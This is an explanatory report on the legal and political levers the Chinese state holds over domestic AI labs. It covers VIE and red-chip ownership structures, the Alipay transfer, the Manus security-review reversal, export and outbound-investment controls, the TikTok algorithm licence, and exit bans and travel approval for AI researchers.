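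Chinese courts have not settled whether VIE contracts are valid. In 2012 the Supreme People's Court ruled on a similar arrangement, in which Chinachem, a Hong Kong company, had paid a mainland company to hold shares in Minsheng Bank for it. The court voided the contracts because they disguised a forbidden foreign investment, but it awarded Chinachem 40% of the value of the shares and dividends. A few years later, the same court refused to void the purchase of a school by Ambow, an education company with a VIE. The ruling gives investors only limited comfort because it concerned the purchase and not the VIE contracts. Since 2020 a Supreme People's Court interpretation has made investment contracts void if they put foreign money into a sector closed to it, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers VIEs.

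### The 2026 pressure to come home

Regulators began to discourage offshore parents more firmly in 2026. They targeted "red chips", companies registered offshore whose business is in mainland China, whether the parent owns that business or controls it through a VIE. The securities regulator told some of them to move their legal home to China before listing in Hong Kong, citing their "relatively low ownership transparency and higher compliance risks" (Macau Daily Times, *Beijing tightens the IPO gate to Hong Kong*). It said this affected only a small number of companies, but a Beijing lawyer estimated that officials had asked 70 to 80% of applicants for overseas listings to unwind their red-chip structures (Financial Times, *Chinese companies rush to dismantle ‘red-chip’ structures*).

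The move towards direct listings had already started. ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* counts 38 direct listings in Hong Kong and 31 through offshore parents in 2024, then 102 direct and 29 offshore in 2025. Listings through VIEs are rarer still. They made up 28 of the 470 overseas listings cleared since the 2023 rules took effect, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026), and took about 475 days to clear, compared with 252 or fewer for other structures. The regulator denied that it had banned VIEs.

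Beijing probably has several overlapping motives for scrutinizing red chips' Hong Kong listings. Sources told Reuters that the NDRC worried officials could not properly oversee how red chips spent the money they raised (Khaleej Times, *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny*, 2026). Lawyers and bankers also pointed to Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing later ordered the companies to undo the deal. One lawyer told ION Analytics that China finds it hard to regulate a company in real time once its headquarters are abroad.

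StepFun moved first, converting its Shanghai company into a joint-stock company on 3 April 2026, which let it list directly. Its state investors had their own reason to want this, because investing in an offshore parent requires extra approvals.

Moonshot's restructuring was harder because it had raised more than $2.2 billion offshore. It first asked regulators for an exemption to keep its VIE, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026), but told shareholders in May that it would dismantle its offshore structure. By November it was deactivating the Cayman parent and moving investors' stakes to its main Chinese company, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

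Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, held almost 79% of its Chinese company in April but 51.8% in August, when WireScreen examined the filings. His share probably fell because investors were moving from the offshore register to the Chinese one. Founders often hold shares in a VIE as nominees, so neither percentage shows how much of Moonshot Yang really owned.

Unwinding a VIE takes six to twelve months and can trigger several taxes. Foreign investors must then follow China's exchange controls when they sell, and must usually hold their shares for 12 months after a listing. But they own shares in the company that runs the business, so they can more easily rely on the Foreign Investment Law's promise of compensation for expropriation. Unwinding also makes the business a simpler target for Beijing, because one Chinese company then has the licence, the staff and the shareholders.

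### Who owns the labs

| Company | Legal home of the parent | Main known holders |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Cayman Islands; private | Global investors about 60%, founders 20%, employees 20% |
| Alibaba | Cayman Islands; listed in New York and Hong Kong | Widely spread public shareholders |
| Tencent | Cayman Islands; listed in Hong Kong | Prosus, a Dutch investment group, about 23%; founder Ma Huateng about 8% |
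| MiniMax | Cayman Islands; listed in Hong Kong | Founder Yan Junjie 22.7%; Alibaba 12.6% |
| Moonshot | Moving from the Cayman Islands to China | Yang Zhilin; Alibaba, Tencent and others |
| StepFun | China; private | Shanghai state investors, Tencent and others |
| Zhipu | China; listed in Hong Kong | Eight holders acting together, 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | China; private | Liang Wenfeng 81.6% in August 2026, diluted to about 67.4% by the November funding round |

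These figures vary in reliability. ByteDance publishes no share register, so its figures are the company's own description. Tencent's figures date from 2025. MiniMax's and Zhipu's come from listing documents and WireScreen's records. StepFun's new register was not yet available in August 2026. Reports of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot range from the mid-teens to 36%. DeepSeek contrasts most clearly with the offshore companies, because its founder and Chinese investors hold it directly or through mainland partnerships.

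Foreign shareholders seldom control these companies. At Alibaba, a group of senior managers has the right to nominate most of the board. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, held 72.1% of its votes when it listed, because some of his shares carry extra votes. If Beijing persuaded him to cooperate, other shareholders could outvote him on few matters, although Cayman law would still require the directors to act in the company's interests.

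### How Alipay left Alibaba

Alibaba lost its payment business, Alipay, in this way. In early 2009 Alibaba Group owned Alipay through a foreign-registered subsidiary. Yahoo held about 43% of Alibaba Group, and the Japanese company SoftBank held roughly 30%.

China's central bank was preparing to license payment companies. The rules it published in June 2010 let Chinese-owned companies apply but left the conditions for foreign-owned ones to be decided later. Without a licence, Alipay would have had to stop operating in September 2011. Alibaba transferred Alipay in two steps, in June 2009 and August 2010, to a Chinese company owned by Jack Ma and a colleague, Simon Xie. The company paid about CNY 330 million ($50 million) for a business that analysts thought was worth billions.

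Alibaba at first kept control of Alipay through variable interest entity (VIE) contracts. In early 2011 the central bank asked licence applicants to declare whether foreigners controlled them by contract, and Ma ended the contracts. Alipay received its licence in May. That same month, Yahoo told its shareholders about the transfer of Alipay and said that it and SoftBank had learned of it only on 31 March. Alibaba replied that its board had discussed the matter in 2009. Yahoo's shares fell about 7% in a day.

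Alipay's shares, profits and future licence had moved to Ma's company. Yahoo and SoftBank kept the same percentages of Alibaba, the Cayman parent, which no longer owned Alipay.

The shareholders reached a settlement in July 2011. Alipay would pay Alibaba 49.9% of its pre-tax profit for technology and services, and keep processing Alibaba's payments on favourable terms. If Alipay listed or someone bought it, Alibaba would receive 37.5% of its value, but no less than $2 billion and no more than $6 billion. The limits took effect at these values:

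$2 billion / 37.5% ≈ $5.3 billion

$6 billion / 37.5% = $16 billion

Alibaba's shareholders would have gained nothing more from the sale if Alipay's value had risen above $16 billion. Yahoo's 43% share of the payment would have been between $0.9 billion and $2.6 billion.

Alibaba negotiated better terms in 2014, before its New York listing. In 2019 it exchanged its claim on profits for 33% of Ant, Alipay's parent. Ant sought a valuation of about $320 billion in its 2020 listing, which would have made that stake worth roughly $106 billion. Under the 2011 limit, Alibaba would have received $6 billion.

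Yahoo and SoftBank got this compensation by bargaining; no court ordered Ma to return anything. He wanted their cooperation with Alibaba's future plans, including a listing and a buyback of much of Yahoo's stake. Some Yahoo shareholders unsuccessfully sued Yahoo in California over what it had told them.

Ma always said that the licence rule had forced him to transfer the business, while critics noted that he personally benefited. In either case, the central bank made foreign control an obstacle to getting the licence, and Ma moved the business himself, so the bank never had to issue an order against Alibaba's Cayman parent.

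### Whether a Cayman parent would stop Beijing

*China targets listing structure of offshore IPOs to require ministry approval*, an older report in Hong Kong's The Standard, correctly describes offshore parents as outside Beijing's legal jurisdiction, but the companies beneath them are within it. Officials could make Chinese ownership a condition of a lab's licence, as the central bank did with Alipay, and press the nominee shareholders to sell their shares to a state company. The foreign-owned subsidiary would have to release its pledge over those shares, but it is also a Chinese company, and officials can summon the person who signs for it. If the subsidiary held the model weights, it could sell or license them to the new owner. A Cayman judge could condemn these steps but could not reverse an entry in a Beijing company register.

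An offshore structure protects more when part of the business is outside China. MiniMax earned over 70% of its revenue outside the mainland in the first nine months of 2025. Beijing could not directly seize the company's foreign bank accounts, its contracts with foreign customers or any copy of its model weights on a server abroad. It would need the parent's directors to hand these over, and would probably get the directors to do so by pressuring a founder who lives in China.

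A takeover would still be expensive for foreign investors, and perhaps for China. ByteDance bought back employees' shares in 2025 at a price that valued it at about $330 billion:

60% × $330 billion ≈ $198 billion

This rough estimate covers outside investors' holding in the whole group, and they would lose much less if only its AI team were handed over. Tencent's and Alibaba's shareholders include pension funds and small savers around the world, so taking over either company could disrupt stock markets well beyond Hong Kong.

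Some investors, Prosus for example, might bring claims against China under its 2001 investment treaty with the Netherlands. The treaty has a broad arbitration clause, but Prosus would have to persuade the tribunal that shares in a Cayman parent count as an investment in China. The United States has no such treaty with China. American investors could sue the parent for misleading them, but Alibaba and its peers warn in their filings that the government could disrupt the VIE. Any damages would also come out of the parent's offshore money, which belongs to all its shareholders.

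A dispute at Moonshot suggests that private claims move slowly. Recurrent.ai, an earlier company of Yang's, and some of its investors accuse him and a co-founder of setting up Moonshot without permission from Recurrent.ai's board. Yang denies wrongdoing. According to the Reuters report *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (AsiaOne, 2026), the case has been in arbitration in Hong Kong since 2024, and the claimants want shares that could be worth more than $700 million. Over the same period, Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, raised billions of dollars and prepared to list.

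The strongest evidence that foreign shareholders have little protection comes from the private tutoring industry. In July 2021, Beijing ended most for-profit tutoring in school subjects and expressly barred foreigners from holding tutoring companies through VIEs. Shares in TAL Education, one of the largest of these companies, fell about 70% in New York in one day. The government offered shareholders no compensation, and no shareholder is known to have won any from China.

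Foreign investors did not abandon China permanently, however. Companies raised $37 billion in new Hong Kong listings in 2025, more than three times the 2024 total. This suggests that seizing an AI lab would damage China's access to capital only temporarily. But the recovery came four years later, after the government had eased its campaign, so it does not prove that investors would return after a seizure.

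Beijing also seems to value access to foreign capital less than it used to. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) mentions news reports that officials now want ByteDance, Moonshot and other large technology companies to get approval before accepting American money. DeepSeek raised its 2026 funding at home. The threat of losing foreign capital therefore restrains Beijing less than it did when Alibaba settled with Yahoo.

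A joint project with the United States could deal with American investors' claims in the agreement itself. The two governments negotiated a similar settlement in 1979, when China agreed to pay $80.5 million on American claims of about $197 million (about 41 cents on the dollar) for property the Communists had taken.

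## State approval for selling or moving AI technology abroad

Foreign investors own large stakes in several Chinese AI companies, but the Chinese government can stop them from buying control of one. It can also stop a lab from sending technology or data abroad. In April 2026, officials ordered Meta to give up Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. A joint project that included a Chinese lab would need approval from many of the same officials.

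### How the security review works

China uses its foreign investment security review to clear, restrict, ban or unwind foreign investments on national security grounds. The NDRC houses the review office and leads the reviews jointly with the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). The rules, NDRC's *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020), took effect in January 2021.

Anyone planning a foreign investment in the arms industry or near a military site must file it, however small the stake. In other important sectors, including information technology and "key technologies", the parties must file if the foreign investor would gain "actual control". An investor has actual control if it holds at least half the shares, or if a smaller stake gives it major influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

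1. Consultation: the parties may discuss the deal with the office before they file.
2. Filing: the office has 15 working days to decide whether the deal needs a review.
3. General review: within 30 working days, the office clears the deal or opens a special review.
4. Special review: within 60 working days, which it can extend, the office clears the deal, clears it on conditions that the parties accept in writing, or prohibits it.
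5. Reversal: if the parties have already completed a prohibited deal, they must sell the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the earlier state of affairs.

Without an extension, the whole procedure takes up to 105 working days, or about five months, not counting time the parties spend supplying extra documents. They are not allowed to complete the deal in the meantime, but they can change it or withdraw.

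Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final, so the parties cannot ask for reconsideration or sue. Owners whose property the state expropriates have more legal recourse, at least formally.

Few prohibitions become public, partly because companies often sound out officials while still designing a deal, as Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* explains. If the risk looks too high, they change the deal or drop it. The penalties for not filing are mild at first, and the Measures set no fine. The office orders the parties to file and adds a negative entry to the state's credit records, but it orders a sale only if they refuse.

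### Meta buys Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as market research. It works largely by dividing a task among existing language models. Its maker was therefore not a frontier AI lab, and Meta was not buying a frontier model's weights.

Xiao Hong, the founder of Manus, started an earlier software company in Wuhan in about 2015. According to a legal analysis published by Chambers, engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in 2022, built the early version of Manus. A Singapore company, also called Butterfly Effect, was set up in about 2023. Manus launched in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of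 more than $100 million.

American rules gave start-ups like Manus a reason to leave China. Since January 2025, the United States has restricted its investors from funding some Chinese AI companies. *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes investors pressing companies to close their Chinese operations, move their staff and stop serving Chinese customers. Each of these steps could reassure the US government but make the Chinese government more suspicious.

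Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025. The companies never published a price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta promised that Manus would have no continuing Chinese ownership and would end its services in China, according to Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025). The deal closed in December, and Meta began integrating the business.

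MOFCOM announced on 8 January 2026 that it would look into Meta's acquisition of Manus. In March, the press reported that officials had advised two Manus executives not to leave China. On 27 April, the NDRC published a single sentence prohibiting the acquisition and requiring the parties to undo it. According to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the American law firm O'Melveny, this was the first time China had used the Measures to unwind a completed deal.

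### How a Chinese rule reached a Singapore company

Meta, an American company, had bought Manus, which was formally a Singaporean company. Because the Measures apply to investments in China, Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* raised the question of what gave Beijing jurisdiction over the sale.

Chinese law most likely covers the Manus sale through the word "indirectly", since the Foreign Investment Law and the Measures both apply to investments that foreigners make in China directly or indirectly. An indirect investment would usually mean buying an offshore parent and so gaining control of the Chinese company beneath it. Manus is a harder case because it had closed most of its Chinese business before the sale. Morgan Lewis writes that the original Chinese company no longer existed, while a commentary by the state broadcaster CCTV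 described a company with a few minor operations left.

In most translations, the order prohibits the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project" without naming a company. Chambers and O'Melveny both take this wording as a sign that officials looked beyond the corporate structure. On Chambers' reading, the NDRC treated the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one process that began in China and ended in American control.

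That may be too much to read into one word. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) translates the phrase as "the Manus acquisition project", where "project" means the deal itself. The Chinese phrase can be read either way.

A commentary from an account affiliated with CCTV, summarised in Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*, later gave a fuller explanation. In it, the lawyer Shen Ziying argued that Manus counted as important information technology, that Meta would gain actual control, and that the companies should have filed the deal but had not. The commentary added that the review can look past a company's Singaporean registration if its technology, staff and data come from China. Zhou (2026), also a lawyer, suggests in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the main concern may have been losing ground to the United States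 in AI.

All of this is interpretation after the fact, because the order cites no article and gives no reasons. Nobody can appeal it, so the NDRC may never have to explain how much Chinese work brings a foreign company under its authority.

Beijing also needed Meta and Manus to obey, although both were based abroad. Morgan Lewis notes that officials can put pressure on a buyer with business in China and on founders with family there. They could put much less pressure on a foreign buyer with no Chinese business and founders with no ties to China.

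### Laws that MOFCOM only promised to consider

The security review is the only procedure known to have led to a decision against the Meta-Manus deal. In January, MOFCOM's spokesman had promised to assess it under the laws on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. He also reminded companies that data transfers and cross-border mergers must follow Chinese law. No agency has published a finding that Manus or Meta broke any of these rules.

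Officials had practical reasons to choose the security review. O'Melveny notes that export and data rules would not have let them reverse a change of ownership. They could have tried merger control, but unlike the security review, it would have required the competition regulator to have evidence of harm to competition and to publish its reasons.

### What the order could not undo

The separation took about four months. In June, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta had put up a data barrier between the two companies. In August, some of Manus's former investors bought the company back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). By early September, the founders were running Manus as an independent company again.

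The order was supposed to restore the situation before the sale to Meta, but the ownership ended up different. Benchmark, an American investor that had been the largest shareholder before the sale, did not take part in the buyback. Tencent, a Chinese company, took over Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder. There is no public evidence that officials demanded this.

Data was also difficult to separate. Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December 2025. Those users could save a copy and restore it two days later. Manus attributed the deletion to rules in "specific jurisdictions" without naming China.

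Meta's engineers will still know what they learned from working with Manus for several months. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether Meta had kept any code, though there is no public evidence that it did. A joint project would create the same problem for every member. If Beijing withdrew a lab after a year, it could get the shares back, but the foreign partners would still know how the lab trained its models.

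The order kept Manus out of American control, but it did not reverse the company's move to Singapore. In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August, Manus told its users that it stores its data in Singapore and the United States.

### Other permissions a lab may need

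The security review is about who controls a company. A lab could need several other permissions to send its technology, data or people abroad.

| What leaves China | Main rule | Who decides | What the lab may need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed technology | Catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export | MOFCOM, with the science ministry | A licence for restricted technology; prohibited technology cannot leave |
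| Military and dual-use items | Export Control Law | MOFCOM and military authorities | An export licence |
| Important or personal data | Data Security Law and personal data law | CAC | A security assessment, a certificate or a standard contract |
| Assets put into a foreign venture | Outbound investment regulation | NDRC and MOFCOM | Approval or filing, and possibly a security review |

The catalogue covers only some AI technology. Its entry on information processing includes speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interfaces, but Chambers points out that the controls cover only technology designed specifically for Chinese and China's minority languages. The same entry also covers systems that recommend content to individual users. According to Morgan Lewis, even the July 2025 update has no entry for large language models, generative AI or AI agents. The lack of such an entry is consistent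 with DeepSeek publishing its models' weights.

An exporter of restricted technology must obtain a letter of intent before holding substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer, and then a licence for the signed contract. If MOFCOM added frontier models to the restricted list, a lab would need official permission before it could seriously discuss a transfer with a joint project.

Beijing can act quickly if the catalogue leaves something out. The Export Control Law lets MOFCOM, with the State Council's approval, impose temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years. Officials could use these controls to restrict an unreleased model while they wrote a permanent rule. The law also covers transfers from Chinese people or companies to foreigners, so a technology can count as exported without crossing the border.

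Data rules apply most clearly to a lab's training data and user records. Sending "important data" abroad requires an assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials define important data by the harm it could do to security or the economy. It is less clear how the rules apply to model weights. The Data Security Law defines data broadly enough to include them, but they are not necessarily important data.

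### The outbound investment regulation

The State Council published a regulation on outbound investment on 1 June 2026, and it took effect a month later. Work on the regulation had started long before the Manus case, although it looks like a response to it. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* traces it to the State Council's 2025 plan for new rules and notes that the official documents mention no particular case. According to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment*, the State Council approved it on 17 April, ten days before the NDRC's order.

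China's rules on outbound investment cover residents of China as well as companies. They can apply to an investor who puts assets, shares or money into a foreign venture and receives ownership, control or similar rights in return. A founder who exchanged a lab's technology for a share in an international consortium would probably be making an outbound investment.

Article 13 of the outbound investment regulation bars investors from transferring prohibited technology abroad by sending engineers, training foreign staff or giving remote technical guidance. They need permission to transfer restricted technology in any of these ways. Some Chinese investors had treated such transfers as a grey area, but Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) concludes that the regulation removes the ambiguity. Article 13 still relies on the export lists to define which technology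 is prohibited or restricted. If no list covers a lab's training method, the article does not by itself forbid an engineer from explaining it in Singapore.

Article 15 is broader, providing for a security review of any outbound investment that may affect national security and of later transfers of the foreign assets. If Manus moved to Singapore today, officials could examine the move without waiting for an American buyer. As of June, the government had not published the review's thresholds or procedure.

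The fines could be large for a valuable lab. If an investor fails to obtain a required approval and then ignores an order to correct this, the State Council regulation allows a fine of 0.5% to 1% of the amount invested. For DeepSeek, at its November valuation, this would be:

0.5% × CNY 615.5 billion ≈ CNY 3.1 billion

1% × CNY 615.5 billion ≈ CNY 6.2 billion

Officials can also order the investor to sell the foreign shares, which would probably worry a founder more.

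### American money in leading labs

Even a small American investment may now need the Chinese government's approval. Sinolytics' *No more middle ground* cites media reports that officials informally advised ByteDance, Moonshot and StepFun to get approval first.

This goes further than the published Measures, which require a technology company to file only if the foreign investor would gain actual control. An American fund buying 2% of Moonshot with no special rights would fall well short of control. If the reports are right, officials are using informal guidance to control deals that the security review was not written to cover. A lab that ignored the guidance might break no published rule, but it would still need regulators' approval to launch its next chatbot or list its shares.

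### TikTok's American business

In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation technology to its catalogue of restricted exports. TikTok uses this technology to choose which videos each user sees. ByteDance then needed a licence to sell the algorithm to an American buyer, so Beijing could veto any sale that included it.

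The veto became more valuable after Congress passed its law against TikTok in 2024 and the Supreme Court upheld it. In September 2025, after trade talks in Madrid, a senior CAC official described a framework under which ByteDance would license the algorithm, and said the Chinese government would review the technology export according to law.

On 22 January 2026 the companies announced a joint venture to run TikTok's American service. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the American law counts a company as controlled by a foreign adversary. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, each took 15%. The venture protects American users' data, retrains the algorithm on it and moderates content. ByteDance kept TikTok's American advertising and e-commerce business.

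Neither the full licence terms nor any Chinese export licence for the algorithm is public. Beijing evidently allowed the deal to go ahead, but it is unclear how much of the original code the American venture received and how far it may change that code.

Beijing had more to gain from approving the TikTok deal than the Manus deal. If it had refused a licence for TikTok's algorithm, ByteDance might have lost the American business and received little for it. With a licence, ByteDance could keep a stake and part of the business, and Beijing could use its consent in trade talks. Meta wanted to buy all of Manus, including the team, and offered the Chinese government nothing comparable.

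### Permission for a joint project

The TikTok deal is the more useful precedent for a joint project. Beijing could let a lab license its weights and methods to the project while the Chinese company kept its ownership. If the project also bought control of the lab, the NDRC could approve the purchase on conditions, such as equal access to every new model for Chinese engineers. MOFCOM could license the technology, and the CAC could approve the data transfers. These agencies would be unlikely to delay the project for long if China's leaders had already agreed to it.

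An export licence would permit the transfer but not require it. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) can use the security review to stop Liang Wenfeng from selling DeepSeek to foreigners, but not to force him to sell it.

For a joint project, the officials involved would also have to approve the kind of transfer they have recently tried to prevent. Apart from the TikTok licence, they have mostly used these powers to keep AI technology under Chinese control. In 2026 they broke up the Manus deal, tightened the rules on sending engineers abroad and reportedly discouraged American investment in the leading labs.

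## Exit bans and travel approval for AI staff

China's export rules cover technology and its security review covers companies, but much of an AI lab's knowledge is held by its researchers. Officials can impose an exit ban, which forbids a researcher to leave China. According to press reports, they also make some leading AI staff ask permission for each foreign trip, and DeepSeek's parent company has held some employees' passports. Published laws govern exit bans, but no published rule covers travel approval or passport holding at private AI companies.

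### Three ways to keep someone in China

| | Exit ban | Passport custody | Travel approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes it | A court, the police or another state body | An employer or agency | An agency or employer |
| Published basis | Exit and Entry Administration Law, Order No. 841 and other laws | Rules for public officials; none for private AI staff | Rules for public officials and people with access to state secrets; none for private AI staff as such |
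| At the border | Officers turn the traveller back | The traveller has no passport to show | Nothing, unless an agency has also imposed an exit ban |

*In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, uses the example of public officials to distinguish an employer's travel rules from formal exit restrictions. An official who travels without the employer's approval, or doesn't hand back a passport, has generally broken only an internal rule. Border officers can enforce a restriction only after a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified the immigration authorities.

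By the same logic, an Alibaba researcher who had a valid passport and ignored an instruction to seek approval might get through the airport. Few would try, because the agency could then impose a formal ban and the researcher would have to face the employer afterwards.

*China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) notes that academics, public employees and executives of state firms have been subject to passport custody for years. No comparable rule authorizes private labs to hold their employees' passports. The Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport unlawfully, and it lets courts, prosecutors, the police and a few other state bodies seize one while handling a case. A lab that collects passports therefore needs its employees' consent, which they may find hard to refuse.

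Travel approval has a partial legal basis. The State Secrets Law requires people whose work involves state secrets to get approval before going abroad. If officials classified a lab's research as secret, its engineers would need this approval, but the press reports on AI staff do not mention any such classification.

### What the published rules allow

Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, stops Chinese citizens from leaving in six situations:

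- They have no valid travel document, or they refuse border checks.
- They are serving a criminal sentence, or are suspects or defendants in a criminal case.
- They are party to an unfinished civil case and a court has decided that they may not leave.
- They have a conviction for a border offence, or another country has sent them back for illegal entry, residence or work, and a set waiting period has not ended.
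- A State Council department has decided that their departure may endanger national security or interests.
- Another law or administrative regulation bars them from leaving.

Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law lets State Council departments bar citizens from leaving China if they might endanger national security or interests. Of the law's grounds for an exit ban, this one matters most for AI researchers because it does not require any wrongdoing. The revised Counter-Espionage Law gives the Ministry of State Security a similar power over citizens who might harm national security once abroad.

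The last item lets the State Council add grounds by regulation, without going back to the legislature. The Council did so with Order No. 841, which Premier Li Qiang signed and which took effect on 15 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4 lists three grounds for an exit ban, in the English translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

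| Ground | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or a provincial government after an embassy or another body has verified the facts | Six months to three years from the person's return |
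| Violation of export-control, technology-trade or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | MOFCOM and other State Council departments | No limit stated |

In *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a note for multinational companies by the law firm DLA Piper, Zhou (2026) also points out that this kind of ban has no time limit. Officials could in principle leave an engineer under one indefinitely.

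Chinese commentators disagree about how much the technology ground adds. Cheng Xiezhong, a law professor quoted in Asia Times (2026), sees it as one example of the national security dangers that Article 12 already covered. A columnist in the same article stresses the words "may endanger", which let officials act before any harm occurs. The columnist also argues that the order stops foreign companies from obtaining controlled technology by hiring the Chinese engineers who know it.

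Song and Guan read the technology ground more narrowly. They say it applies only to someone who has broken a relevant rule and may thereby endanger industrial or technological security, so officials may not ban people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. The text supports this reading, which leaves much frontier AI work outside the ground because the July 2025 export catalogue does not list large language models. A Qwen researcher who flies to a conference in Vancouver to talk about training methods probably breaks no export rule.

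This reading protects the researcher less than it appears to, because officials could still stop the trip under the older national security ground in Article 12, which requires no violation. A State Council department would only have to decide that the departure might endanger national security or interests, and it could base that decision mainly on the researcher's job.

### What the banned person learns

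Article 6 of Order No. 841 requires the authority that imposes an exit ban to give the person written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and ways to seek redress. This is an improvement for people in ordinary cases, such as someone with an old penalty for a border offence.

The authority may withhold notice of an exit ban if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Bans on AI researchers would nearly always concern technological security, so officials could easily use this exception. Border officers pass on only what the deciding authority has told them to, so a researcher could learn of the ban at the airport but not who imposed it or why, which would make an appeal very difficult.

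Order No. 841 also gives immigration officers more ways to find out why someone is travelling. Under Article 3, they can question an applicant and ask for documents and electronic data. If an engineer described a job interview in Singapore as a holiday, officers could refuse to issue a passport or stop the engineer from leaving.

Companies may start controlling staff travel without an official order. Song and Guan advise them to include foreign trips in their export-control checks, keep written records, and set clear limits on what technical staff may discuss. They name AI among the fields that need particular care. A cautious lab that followed this advice could end up requiring approval for its researchers' trips.

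### Reported limits on AI staff

In one of the first reports, at the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal wrote that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. Officials reportedly worried that travellers might reveal confidential information and that the United States might have them detained, as Canada had detained the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at American request in 2018.

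In March 2025, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the company's parent, High-Flyer, was holding their passports. This is the clearest report of a private lab holding employees' passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* (2026) dates the start of DeepSeek's controls to "earlier this year", but The Information's report suggests that they were at least a year old by then.

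A year later, two Manus executives were reportedly advised not to leave China. No agency has published a formal exit ban on either. Manus was already based in Singapore, so the advice could work only because the two executives were in China at the time. Under Order No. 841, MOFCOM could now impose a formal ban in a similar case, but only after finding that the executives had broken a rule.

The limits then spread to more companies. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May that government agencies had begun requiring some people at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private firms to get approval before travelling abroad. The requirement covered those who did advanced AI work and whom officials considered strategically important. It reportedly applied to founders, researchers and executives, but heise online's *China expands travel restrictions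 for AI talent* said it was unclear how far the restrictions extended within the industry.

The Next Web also wrote that top researchers at these companies were being asked to hand over their passports to their employers. It attributed its account to Bloomberg, but heise online's summary of the same report mentions only travel approval. The evidence that companies other than DeepSeek hold researchers' passports is therefore weak.

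*怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026), by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, summarizes a Bloomberg report from 28 September, two weeks after Order No. 841 took effect. Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval for even short trips abroad. Officials had recently told founders and company heads about the wider limits, and planned to extend them to more people over time. The limits did not ban all travel, and it was unclear whether they applied to the family of every restricted person. Newtalk also reports that there was no evidence that the Manus case had prompted them.

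Herald Economy's *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* (2026), a South Korean account of the same Bloomberg report, adds that ministries had already notified several people. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) describes the change as the state starting to manage private-sector specialists as national security assets.

### How good the evidence is

Nearly everything known about the travel limits on AI staff comes from unnamed people. Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity because the subject was sensitive, and the Taiwanese, Korean and German accounts repeat its reporting without adding sources of their own. No Chinese agency appears to have publicly confirmed the approval requirement, published a list of the people it covers or named the law behind it.

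Song and Guan report that officials at a press briefing presented Order No. 841 mainly as a way to protect Chinese travellers abroad, manage the entry of foreigners and regulate visa agents. They accept that the order is meant to balance openness with security and not to restrict movement. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, is more sceptical. He warned in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials could define the offences vaguely and that outsiders would learn how they used the rules only from actual cases.

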